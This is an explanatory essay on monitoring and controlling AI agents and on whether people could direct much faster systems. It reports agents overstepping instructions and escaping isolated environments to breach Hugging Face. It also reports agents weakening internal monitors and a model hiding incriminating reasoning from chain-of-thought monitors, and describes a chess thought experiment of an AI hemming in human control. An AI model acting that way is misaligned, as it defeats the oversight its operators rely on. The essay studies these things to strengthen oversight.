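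*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar designs, which first use probes that need little compute and then a language model. Those systems are meant to detect people misusing a model, rather than an agent exceeding its instructions.

### What a summary can tell a person

An alert usually reaches a person as a short summary. A result from information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, sets a limit on what that summary can contain. Let X be what the overseer wants to know about the agent's conduct, L the log, and S a summary that a monitor produces from the log alone. Then

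I(X;S) ≤ I(X;L).

As before, I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The proof splits the information that L and S together give about X in two ways:

I(X;L) + I(X;S|L) = I(X;S) + I(X;L|S).

The term I(X;S|L) is the information about X that the summary adds for someone who already has the log. It is zero because everything in the summary that is specific to this run came from the log. The term I(X;L|S), the information about X that the log adds for someone who has the summary, cannot be negative. So the summary contains at most as much information about X as the log does.

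The overseer rarely has time to use all the information in the log. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have leaked a file or not, and a leak shows up in exactly one log entry. Reading the full log settles the question, which gives one bit of information. A reviewer with time for only a random 5% of the entries gets about 0.03 bits, because they will probably miss the entry. A summary that is right 90% of the time about whether a file was leaked gives them 0.53 bits, about 20 times as much, even though it contains less information than the log.

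A very short summary can fully answer the question it was designed for. If the summary is always accurate, the single word "leaked" is enough to show a reviewer that the agent leaked data. But a reviewer who later wants to know whether the agent also deleted a backup can't find out from that word. The monitor's designer has to decide in advance which questions the summary should answer, so the company should keep the log to answer the others.

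The inequality applies only to a monitor that works from the log alone. OpenAI's probes read internal activity that an ordinary log leaves out, and its fourth stage consults network records, so both can supply information that no summary of the log could. A better language model reading the same log can only extract more of the information already in it.

### What OpenAI says it runs

OpenAI began checking whole action sequences after problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) explains that the model kept trying when it met a barrier, where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one case it published research results on a public website although its user had told it to post them only on the company's internal chat. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually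 but led to an outcome a person would not have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end, but it timed out before it ran. That rating seems generous, since the harm was avoided by luck. OpenAI gives no catch rate, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

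In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI extended monitoring to all training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, well below the level that Partnership on AI warns of.

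If both half-hours run their full length, the coding agent in the example takes 200 more actions before the pause, and an agent that takes 20 steps a second takes 72,000. These counts exclude actions taken before the monitor detects anything. For its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents, OpenAI runs the second-stage check at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free memory. If the coding agent worked for two hours without ending a turn or condensing its work, it could take 400 actions before the first check. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

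OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the point when the real agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result, and OpenAI had improved the monitors with that incident in mind. The replay tests only detection, and in the real incident staff had seen several warnings before the attack but let the work continue or resume.

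A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been cut off. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In response, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. However, a single success cannot show how many similar events the monitors miss.

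### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor that reads this text can sometimes find a plan to break a rule before the agent carries it out, which is impossible with only a record of completed actions. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is going to do.

Evidence from March 2026 was encouraging because it suggested that most models have little deliberate control over their reasoning, which would make it hard for them to hide anything in it. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities tested whether models could alter their reasoning on request, for example by working through a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this in 0.3%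 of cases when the reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Most of the other models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the highest rate was 36.1%.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, stated that Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls this "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought.

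OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

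The fall in flags is hard to interpret on its own, because a model would draw fewer flags if it behaved better or if its misbehaviour were harder to see. If monitors caught 80% of one model's violations and 40% of the next one's, flags would halve with no change in behaviour. Tests that check the result of an action directly, such as whether a protected file still exists, do not have this problem.

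Some outside experts worry more about later models. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Several experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

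OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it measures how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before release. In September it had concluded that it needs ways to audit models that do not depend on their written reasoning.

### Mistakes that monitor and agent share

A monitor is most useful when it fails in different cases from the agent. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one task out of 100, and a monitor misses 10% of mistakes at random. Then one task in 1,000 ends in an uncaught mistake. If half of the agent's mistakes instead come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares, the monitor misses all of those and 10% of the rest, and the figure rises to 5.5 in 1,000. Adding a second copy of the monitor lowers it only to about 5.05, because the copy shares the misunderstanding too.

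An agent and its monitor are likely to make the same mistakes when they use the same underlying model or models with similar training. A company can reduce the overlap by using a monitor from a different developer, an older model, or fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement. But an older model is usually less capable and may fail to follow what the agent is doing.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as that gap in capability grows. They rated models with Elo scores, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger side should win about ten games in eleven. They had models of different strengths play games in which one side oversees the other. Skill at overseeing rose with general capability, but only between a floor, below which a model was too weak to play, and a ceiling, above which more capability no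 longer helped.

They also modelled a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds was:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor planted in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated war game | 9.4% |

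The chances were lower still when the overseen system was stronger. The code game most closely resembles monitoring a coding agent, and 10% is poor protection. However, the stronger side in these games is trying to defeat the overseer, so the results apply more to deliberate deception than to ordinary mistakes. Debate's large advantage also suggests that the form of oversight matters a great deal, and that a company could gain more by changing what the monitor checks than by using a slightly stronger monitor.

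Combining models has some support from practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. A later version with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same arrangement lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Because the models and the oversight changed together, it is impossible to tell how much the second agent contributed, but it did not prevent obvious mistakes.

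### Who checks the monitor

Monitors need protection from the agents they watch. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during routine coding tasks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). A company should therefore run the monitor where the agent has no permission to change it, and treat any silence from the monitor as a fault to investigate.

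Even an intact monitor may check for the wrong things. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take a long time to appear in ordinary use. The company therefore uses auditor agents, which vary tasks and surroundings to provoke a model into misbehaving, then test whether the safeguards detect and contain the misbehaviour. These auditors are also AI systems, so they could miss the same problems as the monitor.

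If another AI system checked the auditor, that system would need checking too. A person can do the final check because checking a monitor takes far less work than checking an agent. The seeded-error test from the previous section also works on software, and the number of test cases it needs does not grow with the number of actions the monitor reads. People still have to write those cases and repeat the test whenever the agent's model changes. The comparison of Astra with Sol shows how much a new model can change what a monitor can detect.

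### Permissions, delays and rate limits

The other approach is to give the reviewer less to check. Suppose the coding agent works on a copy of the billing system, and 170 of its 200 hourly actions affect only that copy. The remaining 30, such as installing outside software or sending messages, go to the reviewer. A reviewer who can check 120 actions an hour is then busy a quarter of the time, and by the queueing formula each review takes 40 seconds on average, including the wait. The agent works as fast as before, and most of its mistakes can now do little damage.

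How strict an agent's permissions need to be depends on its tools and memory as well as its task. Partnership on AI considers an agent with a fixed set of tools and no memory between sessions easier to contain than one that chooses and combines its own tools and remembers earlier work. It also calls for stronger controls when the stakes are high, such as when an agent handles sensitive financial data or can alter critical code.

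After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and cut the standing privileges of the accounts in them. By November it was training its most advanced models with no live internet access. OpenAI says this work caused great cost and delay to its research, and in mid-August many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to the new systems. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI had meant to isolate its earlier environments too, and it now says the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

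The harness can make some irreversible actions reversible for a while by holding an outgoing email in a queue, or keeping a deleted file in a recovery folder, and completing the action only after a set time. If corrections take five minutes on average and their times follow the same random distribution as in the queueing formula, a ten-minute hold leaves time for 86% of them, and a 15-minute hold for 95%. A hold might have helped with the research results that OpenAI's model published by mistake. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already seen it and went on to use the method.

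A *rate limit* caps how much the agent can do in a given period. For the agent that may transfer up to $1,000 at a time without approval, a cap of $2,000 a day would limit the company's daily loss to $2,000, however late the correction comes. The cap should apply to the bank account rather than to each agent, because a thousand agents with separate caps could together spend $2 million a day. For ordinary work, it is hard to set a cap that is low enough to limit harm but high enough for the busiest legitimate day.

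### Checkpoints and automatic stops

A checkpoint is a point at which the agent has to wait for a person, whether or not anything looks wrong. If the agent works for w minutes and then waits for d minutes, it is active for

w / (w + d)

of the time. With ten minutes of work and five of waiting, that is 10/15, or 67%.

| Work between checkpoints | Wait at each checkpoint | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
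| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 67% |
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 86% |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 92% |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 25% |

Less frequent checkpoints waste less time but give the person more actions to judge at each one. The coding agent takes about 33 actions in ten minutes and 200 in an hour. The tradeoff is much worse for a faster agent. An agent that takes 20 actions a second would reach a checkpoint set at every 33 actions in under two seconds. If it then waited five minutes for review, it would be active about 0.5% of the time. If it stopped every ten minutes instead, the person would have 12,000 actions to review at each checkpoint and would need a monitor to make sense of them.

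The harness also needs a rule for when nobody responds to an alert. OpenAI's August procedure gives staff 30 minutes to clear a serious alert and then expects them to pause the work, so the pause still depends on somebody acting. A stricter design would have the software stop the work at 30 minutes unless a person had cleared the alert. An absent or confused responder would then delay the work instead of leaving a possibly harmful agent running. However, every neglected false alarm would also halt useful work.

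In November OpenAI introduced software called Control Room that makes such stops easier. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system. Each research job has an identification number, which the software running the model uses to check with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitoring system signals that a job should end, Control Room rejects all further requests from that job, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. The delay comes from stored permissions that take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. At 20 steps a second, an agent could still take 700 steps in that time, compared with two for the coding agent.

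Control Room also refuses every request if it breaks down, a design engineers call *fail-closed*. This is safer than letting agents run unsupervised, but one fault can halt a large amount of research. The stop applies only to the model's output, so a program the agent has already started, such as a long data transfer, may need a separate stop.

### A legal limit on autonomous action

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes making the checkpoint a legal requirement. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is more concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe than with everyday errors. Regulators often treat the computing power used to train a model as a sign of danger. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Osogami objects that agents now gain much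 of their ability from computation while they run, which a limit on training does not cover. That computation is hard to regulate directly because agents can store results, reuse them and share them with other agents.

He proposes to limit the number of actions an agent may take without a person. Developers would first exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Regulators would then extend the limit step by step:

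sequences of T actions are acceptable once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

Under this scheme, a developer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, a proposed limit and the method for counting towards it, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. A regulator would review all three together. When the agent reached its limit, it would have to either stop or continue under a person's careful supervision.

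The proposal has a practical advantage over methods that try to judge whether the world is in a dangerous state, because software can count actions, while nobody can observe the whole internet or list every route to catastrophe. The count also does not depend on how fast the agent works. Osogami concedes that the length of an action sequence does not directly measure risk, but argues that longer sequences widen the range of things an agent can bring about, including harmful ones. Many of the systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed already work similarly.

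What counts as a step is much less clear. Osogami suggests counting only actions with outside effects, such as calls to another company's service, and not the individual words a model generates. But a developer could combine ten such calls into one tool, and a limit of 100 steps would then permit 1,000 calls. He answers that an agent is not ready for release if its possible actions are too open-ended to check one by one. Taken literally, that would exclude the coding agent from the example, because one of its actions, "run command", can start any program. Osogami accepts that a regulator would have to define steps separately for each type of agent. The regulator would also need to examine every change to the tools.

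It is also difficult to gather enough evidence of safety, because the number of sequences grows so fast with their length that testers can try only a sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a million causes a disaster, they would need about three million runs without one. If the disaster is human extinction, a one-in-a-million risk is still far too high. Osogami himself warns that an advanced agent might recognise a test and behave well until its release, in which case even three million runs without a disaster would be weak evidence that it is safe.

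The limit also does little to prevent harms that take only a few steps, such as leaking a password file, which an agent can do in two. Osogami could reply that his proposal is about catastrophes, which presumably take longer, but a company might wrongly treat compliance with the legal limit as proof of general safety.

When agents cooperate, Osogami proposes counting their actions together, as a connected graph. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together through a message board that nobody had authorised, so a count based on planned cooperation would have treated them as separate. Osogami also does not settle how to make an agent halt reliably. He suggests building the limit into the agent's own objective, but a count kept by the harness would be safer because it would not rely on the agent to comply.

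A limit approved in advance would fit the AI Act's general method, which relies heavily on checks before a product reaches the market. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this method suits agents badly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They also think that occasional monitoring by regulators is not enough to oversee agents and intervene where necessary. Because an agent's risks can change after release, an autonomy limit would also need regular revision. Osogami says that his scheme would slow the spread of autonomous agents, as he intends.

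A cap on the number of actions an agent may take seems most useful as a backstop. It would eventually stop an agent that had gone wrong unnoticed, which neither a monitor nor a list of permissions guarantees. The action count is too easy to distort to be a good measure of how dangerous an agent is.

### What is left for people to judge

Monitors and limits relieve different bottlenecks:

| Measure | What it relieves | What a person still has to judge |
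|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor | The amount an overseer must read | Whether an alert is real and how to respond |
| Automatic stop | The delay before an agent halts | Whether the work can resume |
| Narrow permissions | The number of actions that need review | What access the job requires |
| Holding actions before release | The delay, for irreversible actions | What to cancel |
| Rate limit | The damage done during the delay | How much loss is tolerable |
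| Checkpoint | The delay, since the agent waits | Whether the work so far is sound |

None of these lets a person send more information to the agent. If different errors need different remedies, as under Ashby's law, stopping the agent does not supply the remedy. Software can supply some remedies. According to Telukunta and colleagues, research on guardrails, the software checks around a model, has moved towards telling the agent why its plan was flagged so that it can revise the plan. They report that this works better than only allowing or blocking an action.

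For most companies, permissions are the better place to start. They work at any speed, cost little to run and do not depend on recognising bad intentions. Monitors become necessary where the job requires dangerous access, because permissions cannot separate proper from improper use of a customer database when both involve the same command. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, and more on the model's own good behaviour and controls in the surrounding system once people use the model for real work.

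Monitors and limits can also be linked. Telukunta and colleagues borrow the *error budget* from the engineers who keep large websites running. A company decides how many bad decisions it will tolerate in a month, gives agents more freedom while they stay well below that number, and takes freedom away as they approach it. The idea comes from practitioners and has little independent evidence behind it. The budget also counts only detected mistakes, so if the monitor gets worse at detecting them, the agents appear to improve and receive more freedom.

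People also have to settle what the agent was supposed to do. When OpenAI's model published its results, it had two conflicting instructions. Its user had told it to post only on the internal chat, but the rules of the public benchmark required participants to submit their results to the website. A monitor can report the conflict and restricted permissions can block the upload, but somebody at the company has to decide which instruction should prevail, based on what the company wants to keep private.

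## Whether people could direct systems far faster than themselves

Even with good monitors and permissions, people have to set an agent's goals and judge its results. Some writers argue that people could not do even this for a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Others reply that people already direct companies and ministries whose work they cannot follow in detail.

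### The slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, imagines a chief executive whose fast-growing company runs 50 times faster than the executive does. A full day at the company lasts under 29 minutes for the executive, which is enough time to read about 7,000 words or check 57 of the 4,800 actions that a single coding agent takes in a day. A year at the company lasts about a week.

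Short delays for the executive become long ones for the company. The last column shows a gap of a thousand to one, which Aguirre uses elsewhere:

| What the executive does | Executive's time | Company's time, 50 to 1 | Company's time, 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a quick question | 1 minute | 50 minutes | 17 hours |
| Thinks over a decision | 5 minutes | 4 hours | 3.5 days |
| Sits through a meeting | 1 hour | 2 days | 6 weeks |
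| Sleeps | 8 hours | 17 days | 11 months |

In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) writes that the employees mean well but cannot stop work for weeks whenever the executive sleeps, so they work around the executive and make more and more decisions themselves. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the analogy quite persuasive.

The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

1. People have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down.
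2. A superintelligence would be far faster than people, and its thinking would be more complex and deeper.
3. Across so large a gap, people could not do these five things in a way that mattered, even if the system shared their aims.
4. People therefore could not meaningfully control a superintelligence.

The third premise is the doubtful one, because speed affects the five abilities differently. Understanding a system and overriding its decisions become much harder, since a person has to keep up with it. But a spending limit that software enforces works at any speed, and an order to shut down takes one bit. Stating a new goal may take only a sentence, although the executive first has to learn that the old one was wrong.

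Aguirre argues separately that limits and off switches would fail too. He regards control as a contest and expects people to lose it to an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. This argument also assumes that the system would resist.

### Speed, bandwidth and goals

The executive in the story has too little time, too much to read, and employees whose goals may drift from the executive's. Each problem alone has different effects.

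Suppose the only problem is speed, and the company stops whenever it needs a decision. If it does a day's work and then waits five minutes for the executive to decide, it is active about 85% of the time, and the executive has lost no control. But if each day's work needs ten such decisions, the company is active only 37% of the time, and its staff have a strong reason to stop asking.

In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre imagines being an employee who works a thousand times faster than his employer and has been asked to invent a fusion reactor. Even as a willing employee, he would wait hours or days to learn whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, so he would probably decide for himself.

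Competition increases the pressure to delegate decisions to AI. In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre considers a chief executive who delegates because rivals are using AI to make faster and better decisions. The AI's advice is good again and again, until the executive only clicks "yes, go ahead". This is a plausible account of how delay leads to loss of control, but people can change the incentive to delegate, and a rule that made every competitor wait would remove much of it. OpenAI's 11-day pause in training in September also suggests that a company will sometimes stop despite the disadvantage, at least after a scare.

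Operators can also run an AI system more slowly. Aguirre's company would match its executive's pace if it ran at one fiftieth of its usual speed. The system would be just as clever, though, so slowing it down would not help an executive who could not understand its plans.

Suppose the executive works at the same speed as the company's staff, but there are 10,000 of them. They do 80,000 hours of work in a day while the executive does eight. That ratio of 10,000 to one is far worse than fifty to one, yet ordinary chief executives manage companies with it. Aguirre's executive may have both problems. An ordinary executive can still react in time, since news of something like a fraud may reach them within a few hours, before the company has changed much.

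Differing goals alone need not prevent control. Aguirre points out that employees may disagree with their chief executive about nearly everything and still do as they are told. Parents, by contrast, try hard to keep their children safe but are not under their children's control. Aguirre calls the first relationship *control* and the second *alignment*. By these definitions, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to mix a poison may be well aligned, but it is not under its user's control.

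Diverging goals are much more dangerous when the executive is also slow, because the company can pursue its own aims for a long time before the executive finds out. The story is therefore strongest as a warning about the two problems together. Aguirre also says that people would have as much chance of controlling a superintelligence as a fern has of controlling General Motors. This comparison is weaker, because a fern cannot state a goal, read a report or cut off the electricity.

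Comparing how long a person and an agent take to do the same job would give a better estimate of the speed gap than comparing transistors with brain cells. Some writers use the latter comparison to put the gap at ten million to one, but a language model needs an enormous number of transistor operations to produce a single word.

### A queen with nowhere to go

A person who must click "yes, go ahead" before anything happens has formal control, but they have *effective control* only if their choice changes the result. A chess thought experiment called the Queen's Dilemma shows how someone can have formal control without effective control.

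In a chess game, an AI plays White, while a human and a second AI share Black. The human gets a turn only after rolling a six, and may then move the queen or pass. The second AI makes all of Black's other moves and can use any piece, including the queen. The die represents the difference in speed between the human and the AI. On average the human gets one in six of Black's turns, and has a 16% chance of getting none of the next ten.

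The human tells the partner to put winning above everything else. Suppose Black wins 60% of games when the human never moves, but only 50% when the human moves the queen freely, because the human is the weaker player. If the partner hems the queen in with Black's own pieces, Black wins 57%, so a partner that aims only to win will do this. The human can still make any legal move on a six, but few moves are legal and none does much harm or good. The wider the gap in skill, the more the partner gains by limiting the human's influence.

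If the queen has 16 equally likely moves, the human's choice carries four bits of information. If the partner leaves the queen only two equally likely moves, the choice carries one bit. If both moves lead to the same result, the choice carries no information about how the game will end, and the human has no effective control.

An agent could do the same to a reviewer without deceiving anyone. Suppose the coding agent needs approval before it changes the live billing database. If it asks only at the end of a week's work, when a refusal would mean starting again, the reviewer can still refuse but will hardly ever do so.

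One reader of the thought experiment replied that it leaves out part of what the human wants. Someone who minds losing the use of the queen wants both to play and to win, so a partner that pursued everything the human wanted would accept a lower chance of winning to let the human make moves that mattered. But if "winning" already includes the value the human places on taking part, the human has no reason to complain.

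This reply is right about what alignment means. The partner follows the instruction, which is narrower than what the person wants. But people rarely state how much success they would give up to keep a say, and they may not know. A person who is unsure whether the partner shares their preferences also needs a queen that can move, in case the partner does not share them. The reply does not cover this case because it assumes the partner is already aligned.

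The reader suggested that a human with an imperfect partner could threaten to play bad moves unless the partner left them some control. The partner could then bargain, or block the queen in completely and play on without its strongest piece, depending on how much it needed the queen. A company has similar leverage over an agent that needs the company's computers and accounts, as long as the agent cannot get them elsewhere.

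### What the impossibility arguments prove

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the more general claim that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He borrows a distinction between what is mathematically proven impossible from stated assumptions and what is called impossible in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that." He aims for a proof. He also complains that researchers have put years into the control problem without showing that it has a solution. That is a fair criticism of their confidence, but it doesn't prove that no solution exists.

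The best mathematical result in this area is related to Alan Turing's work on what computers cannot decide. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it would ever do harm. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker labels the program safe, the program deletes the customer database. If the checker labels it harmful, the program stops without doing anything. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

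The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it still allows one that sometimes returns "don't know", and a company could run only the programs that checker cleared. Aguirre accepts that formally verified systems, which come with a mathematical proof of how they behave, might in theory give people a controlled superintelligence if developers built them with extreme care and extended their abilities gradually. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of how companies now work. Verifying today's language models would be very hard in practice, because nobody can yet define "does no harm" precisely enough to prove it.

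Yampolskiy also considers an AI that must obey every order and is told "Disobey!" It cannot comply, whatever it does. The logic is sound, but safety doesn't depend on obeying contradictory orders.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. One of the five constraints Haider reviews is *incompleteness*. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. To apply this to AI, someone would have to show that "this system is safe" is one of those unprovable true statements.

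An overseer also does not need to predict everything a system will do. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but a simple check can ensure that it plays only legal ones.

*The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* begins by arguing that an AI system needs feedback to keep its effects on the world acceptable. The system must detect and correct those effects, but its finite hardware cannot measure or model every interaction with a more complex world. Every controller has this limit. A thermostat can still keep a room warm without tracking each molecule of air, because only the temperature matters. The argument is stronger when nobody knows which effects matter. Manufacturers regarded CFC refrigerants as safe for decades before chemists worked out that they could damage the ozone layer.

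| Claim | Status | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No checker is right about every program | Proved | A universal safety test |
| No system can obey every possible order | Proved | Obedience to contradictory orders |
| A formal system has truths it cannot prove | Proved in mathematics, applied to AI mostly by analogy | Nothing definite about a particular AI |
| No system can model all its effects | A plausible argument | A guarantee against every side effect |
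| People cannot direct a much faster mind | An analogy with a slow executive | Nothing, without further premises |

Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would also cover easier cases. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, takes the same approach. But failure in the hardest case does not imply failure in the easier ones. He leaves those to future work, though he accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. A coding agent lies between that program and a self-improving superintelligence.

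He would answer that easier cases are little reassurance, because technology will eventually force people to face the hardest one, and where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". He has a point about risks that persist, since a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. But cutting the annual risk to 0.01% would lower the total to about 1%, which is surely worthwhile. Full control would be enough for safety, but its absence does not show how large the remaining risk is.

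### Directing an organisation nobody can follow

The main argument on the other side starts from ordinary institutions:

1. Boards and ministers direct organisations whose work they cannot follow in detail.
2. They do so with goals, budgets and vetoes, which take little information to state.
3. People can use the same methods on AI agents.
4. People can therefore direct agents whose work they cannot follow in detail.

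The first two premises are hard to deny. Suppose a company's board meets for 24 hours a year, while its 10,000 employees work 1,700 hours each. Every hour of meetings has to cover about 700,000 hours of work. The board sees almost none of that work, but it can still close a factory or dismiss the chief executive.

The third premise is weaker. Employees grow up among the people they work for, can go to prison for fraud, and may report a colleague who commits it. They do not work fifty times faster than their auditors. They also differ from one another in their interests and the mistakes they make, whereas a thousand copies of one agent can share a single fault.

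These methods can fail badly even among people. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. His managers had the power to stop him, but he ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades, and he hid his losses in a secret account for more than two years. At fifty times the speed, what took two and a half years would take 18 days. Banks now try to keep trading and record-keeping separate. Companies using AI agents can do the same by having the harness write the log instead of the agent.

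The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that keeping agents under control need not be hard. His methods include sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment) and requiring human approval. One reader objected that a sandbox cannot hold an agent that can hack its way out, and that approval protects people only until an agent learns to persuade them, perhaps by producing excellent plans for a long time. The reader also thought that Lee's argument depended on his doubt that superintelligence will arrive.

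Events in 2026 give some support to each of them. OpenAI's agents escaped environments meant to be isolated, though they were far from superintelligent, so Lee's case cannot rest only on doubts about superintelligence. But staff saw warnings and let the work continue, and stricter use of ordinary precautions could have prevented some of the damage. The objection about persuasion is harder to test. Approving a long series of excellent plans is usually right, and it becomes dangerous only if people stop reading before a bad plan arrives.

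In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that an AI system's advantage over people should be largest in short tasks with quick feedback. Over longer periods, the world is so unpredictable that extra calculation helps less and less. If so, people equipped with short-range AI tools could compete with an AI that has long-range aims.

Unpredictability may reduce the value of foresight much more than the value of speed. If uncertainty about a market doubles every month, a planner with information a thousand times more precise can see only about ten months further ahead, because 2^10 is about 1,000. But a fast agent doesn't have to see far ahead, because it can try something, look at the result and change its plan many times before a person has reacted once.

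The systems of 2026 handle far longer tasks than the systems Barak and Edelman could observe in 2022. But METR's time horizons and the break-in at Hugging Face are on the scale of hours, while the essay was mainly about plans that take months or years. The vending-machine business at the Wall Street Journal, which lost money, fits their view better, though it is only one case.

Barak returned to the subject in January 2025 in "Six Thoughts on AI Safety", an essay he wrote while also working at OpenAI. He still thought humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, but warned that the safety problem would not solve itself. He described the goal of alignment as robust and reasonable compliance with instructions, rather than a love of humanity. This makes his position depend less on the limits of planning and more on whether AI systems can understand what people want. The essay predates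 the incidents of 2026.

### Whether the agent understands what people mean

Yampolskiy illustrates how much an order can leave open with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" The car could stop at once, even in the middle of a motorway. It could wait until stopping was safe, or guess that the passenger wanted a toilet and drive to a rest stop. It could also decide where the passenger ought to go without waiting for an order. Each response relies more on the car's judgment than the one before, so the passenger has to say less.

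People who direct a fast system will have to give it brief instructions and leave the rest to its judgement. The two sides differ mainly on whether that judgement can be relied on. The argument from organisations works if an agent usually fills the gaps as the person would have wished, or makes mistakes that people can find and reverse in time. Aguirre doubts that developers know how to make an AI system care about what people want, rather than act as if it does. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee, which no record of good behaviour can provide.

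Small differences in reliability matter a great deal when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose the fusion engineer has to settle 100 questions that the employer never mentioned. If each answer independently has a 99% chance of matching what the employer wanted, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. At 99.9%, it is 90%. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Aguirre, imagined telling an AI to make money and waking up to find that it had done 20,000 things overnight. If each action had a 99.9% chance of being what its owner wanted, about 20 would not be. Those might be no worse than badly worded emails, but even one forged contract could be a disaster. Finding them by checking all 20,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take 167 hours.

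Aguirre's second objection applies even to a superintelligence that understood everyone perfectly. Such a system would be like a parent, and people would live well only because it chose to look after them. Some people would accept that, and others would want to keep the final say even if they had to give something up for it. Tests of an agent's reliability cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what people want from their lives.

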